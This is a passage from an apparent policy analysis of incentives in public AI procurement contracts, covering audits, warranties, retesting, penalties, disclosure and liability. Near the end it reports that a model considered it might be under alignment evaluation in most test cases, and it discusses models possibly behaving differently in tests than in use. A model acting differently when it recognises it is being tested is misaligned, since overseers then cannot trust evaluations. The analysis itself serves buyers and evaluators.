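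Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the supplier gets no extra fee for this work, so its price has to cover testing. The buyer does pay for audits, which it may carry out once a year or when the system changes substantially. It pays both the auditor and the supplier's reasonable costs, but the supplier bears its own costs if the audit finds that it broke the terms. If those costs were $100,000, a supplier of the $20 million service would lose half of 1 percent of its annual fees by failing an audit, which is a weak incentive. The buyer may also publish the audit's conclusions, and the damage to the supplier's reputation could easily cost it more.

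The main problem is that the annex on accuracy is blank, apart from an instruction to "describe here the required levels of accuracy". In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells calls the clause that relies on it an "empty shell". He expects most buyers to copy industry standards or let bidders propose their own levels, so that the supplier in effect sets the rules. The clauses also contain no terms on acceptance or payment, so a buyer could adopt all of them and still pay the full price before anyone tested the system.

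Some of the blanks are unavoidable, because the Commission cannot know how accurately a model must read, for example, a Portuguese pension form. But it could offer worked examples for common tasks, and Sanchez-Graells reasonably asks for a library of them. He would also have an independent authority approve public purchases of AI. That would help small buyers with no experts, but it would slow down purchases, and officials already complain that AI contracts take too long.

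### Free repairs and narrow warranties

A rule against paying fees for repairs stops a supplier from profiting by correcting its own faults. The Navy adopted such a rule for shipbuilders in 2018. The EU clauses go further by requiring the supplier to correct any breach of the terms immediately, normally without extra pay.

AI companies generally correct their models at no extra charge, so these rules matter most for integrators that bill by the hour. Suppose the $3 million in avoidable failure costs in the example were all for repairs, and an integrator earned an 8 percent fee on that work. Banning the fee would remove the $240,000 the integrator could gain by skipping the evaluation. But if the agency still reimbursed the repairs, the integrator would have no reason to spend $1 million preventing them. The integrator could also label a repair as an upgrade, so the agency needs logs that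 show which part of the system failed.

A warranty could make the supplier pay for repairs and for some of the damage. The Coast Guard's cutter warranty worked because the buyer kept good records and had its own engineer pursue claims. An AI warranty has to cover behavior narrow enough to measure. For example, a supplier might promise to read the payment amount correctly on at least 98 percent of legible forms. Each month, the agency would check a random sample of 2,000 forms and charge the supplier if it found too many errors.

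Chance makes it difficult to set the number of errors above which a supplier must pay. A supplier that exactly meets the 98 percent standard will average 40 errors in a monthly sample of 2,000 forms, but will make more than 40 in almost half of the samples. If suppliers pay only for more than 50 errors, this one will still pay about one month in 20, despite meeting the standard. A supplier that misreads 3 percent of forms will pay about nine months in ten. At ten minutes a form, checking the sample takes the agency's staff about 330 hours a month, which is expensive for a small contract but reasonable for a $20 million one.

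A narrow warranty can also draw the supplier's attention away from everything the warranty leaves out, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. The service could read every payment amount correctly and still send claims to the wrong office. Service credits have the same weakness. Oracle owes Veterans Affairs credits for missing 28 performance measures, but a system can meet its uptime target while it loses doctors' orders. The agency could also use the monthly sample for credits, so that they depend on correct results as well as uptime.

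### Retesting after updates

A test covers only the version tested. Under the EU clauses, the supplier must repeat its assessment whenever it makes a "substantial modification". The definition excludes changes the supplier planned for in its first assessment, and it can plan for many. The clause refers to modifications by the supplier, so it is also unclear whether a supplier that builds on another company's model must repeat the assessment when that company updates the model.

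Full retesting can cost more than it saves. If the supplier updates the model three times a year and each update needs another $1 million evaluation, the retests cost $3 million a year. An agency that keeps its test cases secret and reuses them might repeat the most important tests for $100,000. The contract could let the agency charge the supplier for each repeat, since the supplier decides how often to change the model. The supplier might then put off useful updates, so the contract should let it fix urgent security faults before the model is retested.

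### Suspending use or going back

GSA's clause lets agencies suspend a model's use, and the EU clauses require a way for people to override the system or stop it safely. If the agency pays only for what it uses, each week of suspension costs the supplier about $385,000 of its $20 million in fees. Given the example's failure probabilities, a suspension would have to last almost nine weeks to make the evaluation worthwhile for the supplier, and longer if the supplier saves on computing while the service is off.

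Few agencies could manage without the service for that long. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that military commanders depended so heavily on Anthropic's Claude that, if the company told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement. A supplier whose customer depends on it that much has little reason to fear suspension.

The right to return to an earlier version makes suspending a model more practical, because caseworkers can keep using one they know. The supplier has to pay to keep the old version running and will probably charge for it. The old version may also have security faults that the new one corrects. GSA's 30-day overlap between major versions is a limited form of this right. Zava recommends that private buyers also keep a "warm fallback", a substitute that is ready to take over. The buyer then pays part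 of the cost, but it can stop using the faulty model without the first supplier's help.

### Penalties and concealment

A penalty for failure can also encourage a supplier to hide failures. Suppose the supplier under the service-credit contract discovers a failure that the agency has not noticed. If it reports the failure, it owes $2 million. If it says nothing and the agency has a 40 percent chance of finding out, it would pay $800,000 on average.

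The contract could encourage prompt disclosure by keeping the $2 million credit for a failure that the supplier reports and setting the penalty for hiding one above $5 million. If logs raised the chance of discovery to 80 percent, a penalty above $2.5 million would be enough. This would be better than halving the credit for reported failures and doubling it for hidden ones. The supplier would still report, because reporting would cost $1 million and hiding $1.6 million on average, but the smaller credit would halve the value of the evaluation to the supplier, from $600,000 to $300,000.

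An agency also has to protect a supplier that reports promptly from losing the contract or getting a poor rating just for reporting. Otherwise, a company that expects to lose $20 million a year in fees if it reports will ignore the difference between a $2 million credit and a $5 million penalty. This protection should not cover faults the supplier knew about before launch, or the supplier could release a faulty product, report the faults and avoid the consequences.

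GSA's first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required suppliers to report confirmed or suspected security incidents within 72 hours of discovery. Suppliers also had to send daily updates until they resolved the problem and keep the logs for at least 90 days. The draft offered them no protection in return, and repeated wrong answers would not necessarily have counted as a security incident. The EU clauses impose a broader duty on suppliers to tell the buyer, and correct the problem, whenever they have reason to think that the system breaks the terms. The clauses also require automatic logs, which an optional term lets the buyer read in real time.

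### What suppliers disclose when asked

Agencies could also ask suppliers how well their products work. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, has a standard factsheet with 23 open-ended questions for AI suppliers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) scores 39 completed factsheets on how much they reveal and reports interviews with 19 suppliers and officials.

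Of the 39 factsheets, 21 reported no performance results, although 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. Suppliers that did give figures often left out what they had tested. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer can learn little from that figure without knowing how hard the questions were. None of the reported tests used public data that would let an agency repeat them. Suppliers were much better at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the factsheets got the top score on that.

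Most of the reasons were commercial. Suppliers treated the factsheet as a chance to advertise, and some feared that competitors would get their answers through public records requests. Many had built their products on another company's model and could not find out how that company had trained it. All the suppliers interviewed worked for companies with 200 or fewer employees, so large AI companies may disclose more. The researchers scored how much information the suppliers gave, not its accuracy.

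An agency therefore should not release $3 million based on a factsheet. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the factsheets to start a conversation and suggest adding independent audits, trials and system tests. They did not study whether those additions would lead to better purchases. One official told them that a supplier had given a frank but imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew the question was not a trap. That supports protecting suppliers that disclose problems, though it is only one case.

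### Liability caps and insurance

Raising a supplier's liability cap may encourage prevention less than it appears to. A cap of one year's fees, as in Microsoft's standard agreement, would be $20 million in the example, already twice the cost of the failure. Even with a higher cap, the supplier would owe nothing for a wrong answer unless the contract made it liable for one. The agency should settle what the supplier is liable for before it negotiates the cap.

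The liability cap matters more for rare disasters. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance of a failure that costs $200 million, and the supplier could eliminate that risk for $1 million. The precaution would save $2 million on average, but a supplier whose liability is capped at $20 million would save only $200,000 and will not take it. The cap would have to exceed $100 million for the precaution to save the supplier money. A small company could not pay that much, and a large one might not accept the contract.

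Insurance could cover the rest, as contractors' bonds do in construction. An insurer could lower an AI company's premium if the company runs the evaluation. If the discount exceeds $1 million, the company will pay for the evaluation itself. But if the insurer cannot tell a careful supplier from a careless one, it will charge both the same, and insurance will weaken the incentive to be careful. Insurers also have few past claims to use in estimating the chance of a rare AI failure.

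The EU clauses leave most of this to the rest of the contract. They require the supplier to cover third-party claims for infringement of intellectual property, data protection and similar rights, but contain no general rule for a claimant who receives the wrong amount.

Money cannot repair some of these harms. If the service wrongly stops someone's benefits and they lose their home, a credit to the agency does nothing for them. The prospect of paying can still make the supplier more careful, but the agency also has to limit the damage directly, for example by starting with a small share of claims. If the agency handles a million claims a year, a fault that harms one claimant in 1,000 will harm about 83 people in a month if the service handles every claim, but about four if it handles 5 percent of them. A small trial can miss rarer faults, though. A fault that affects one claim in 10,000 has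 only about a one-in-three chance of appearing in the first month of that trial.

### Higher prices and fewer bidders

Suppliers usually raise their prices to cover strict terms. In the example, a supplier facing the 10 percent credit skips the evaluation and expects to pay $1 million in credits. If competition keeps the supplier's profit the same, the supplier adds $1 million to its price. The agency then pays $1 million more, gets $1 million back on average and still suffers $5 million of failures.

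The withheld payment also raises the price, but it leaves the agency better off. The supplier spends $1 million on the evaluation and expects to lose an average of $300,000 because it may still fail the tests, so it adds $1.3 million to its price. The agency gets the $300,000 back on average and avoids $3 million in failures, for a net gain of $2 million. The term would be worth having at any price increase below $3.3 million. An agency can find out what a term costs by asking bidders for prices with and without it.

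Some companies may not bid at all. In its August 2026 *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause*, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned that GSA's June draft could have a "chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI. The Coalition has an interest in easier terms because it represents companies that sell to the government. But it fairly pointed out that most contractors use or adapt models built by other companies, and cannot force those companies to disclose how the models work or to change their standard terms.

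The Coalition asked GSA not to hold a contractor liable when it breaks the clause because the model's owner refuses to cooperate. This would be fair to a reseller that has no other choice. But a contractor could then avoid liability by choosing the least cooperative AI company, leaving nobody liable for the failure. The June draft had a better approach. Crowell & Moring explains that it set separate duties for the companies that develop, run, adapt and deliver a model, so each would answer for the part it controls. An agency could apply the same idea to payments by withholding money from an integrator for faults in the integrator's search software and seeking a promise about the model from the AI company itself.

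*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some suppliers who had commented on earlier drafts were relieved by GSA's final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

### When tests do not predict use

Whenever payment depends on tests, a supplier may also prepare its product for the test instead of for the job. In the example, if passing the tests made no difference to failures in real use, the supplier would still spend $1 million to earn the $3 million. The agency would see good scores but have the same $5 million of expected failures. The evaluation is worth its cost only if it delivers at least a third of the promised $3 million reduction.

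Secret test cases help because a question becomes less useful for later tests once the supplier has seen it. GSA's first draft let the government run its own tests at any time without showing the supplier the questions. The June draft required the government to explain its findings well enough for a supplier to correct a breach of the clause's rules on truthfulness and neutrality. That is fairer, but the explanation may reveal some of the questions. The agency could explain the type of error and keep most of its examples secret for later tests.

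A model may also recognize that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases. This does not show that the model behaved differently as a result, but a buyer cannot safely assume that a model will behave as well in use as it did in a test it may have recognized. The problem is more serious for agents that can move money or change records than for models that read forms, which have little reason to perform differently in a test.

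An agency can reduce both problems by tying part of the payment to how the system performs on real claims. It could release the $3 million in four quarterly payments, each depending on the results for a random sample of that quarter's claims. If the agency chooses the sample after the model has processed the claims, the supplier can't find out in advance which ones will count, and the model can't process them differently. Even then, a sample of 2,000 claims has only about a 2 percent chance of including a fault that occurs once in 100,000 claims. To prevent rare, serious failures, the agency has to restrict what the system can do without a person's approval.
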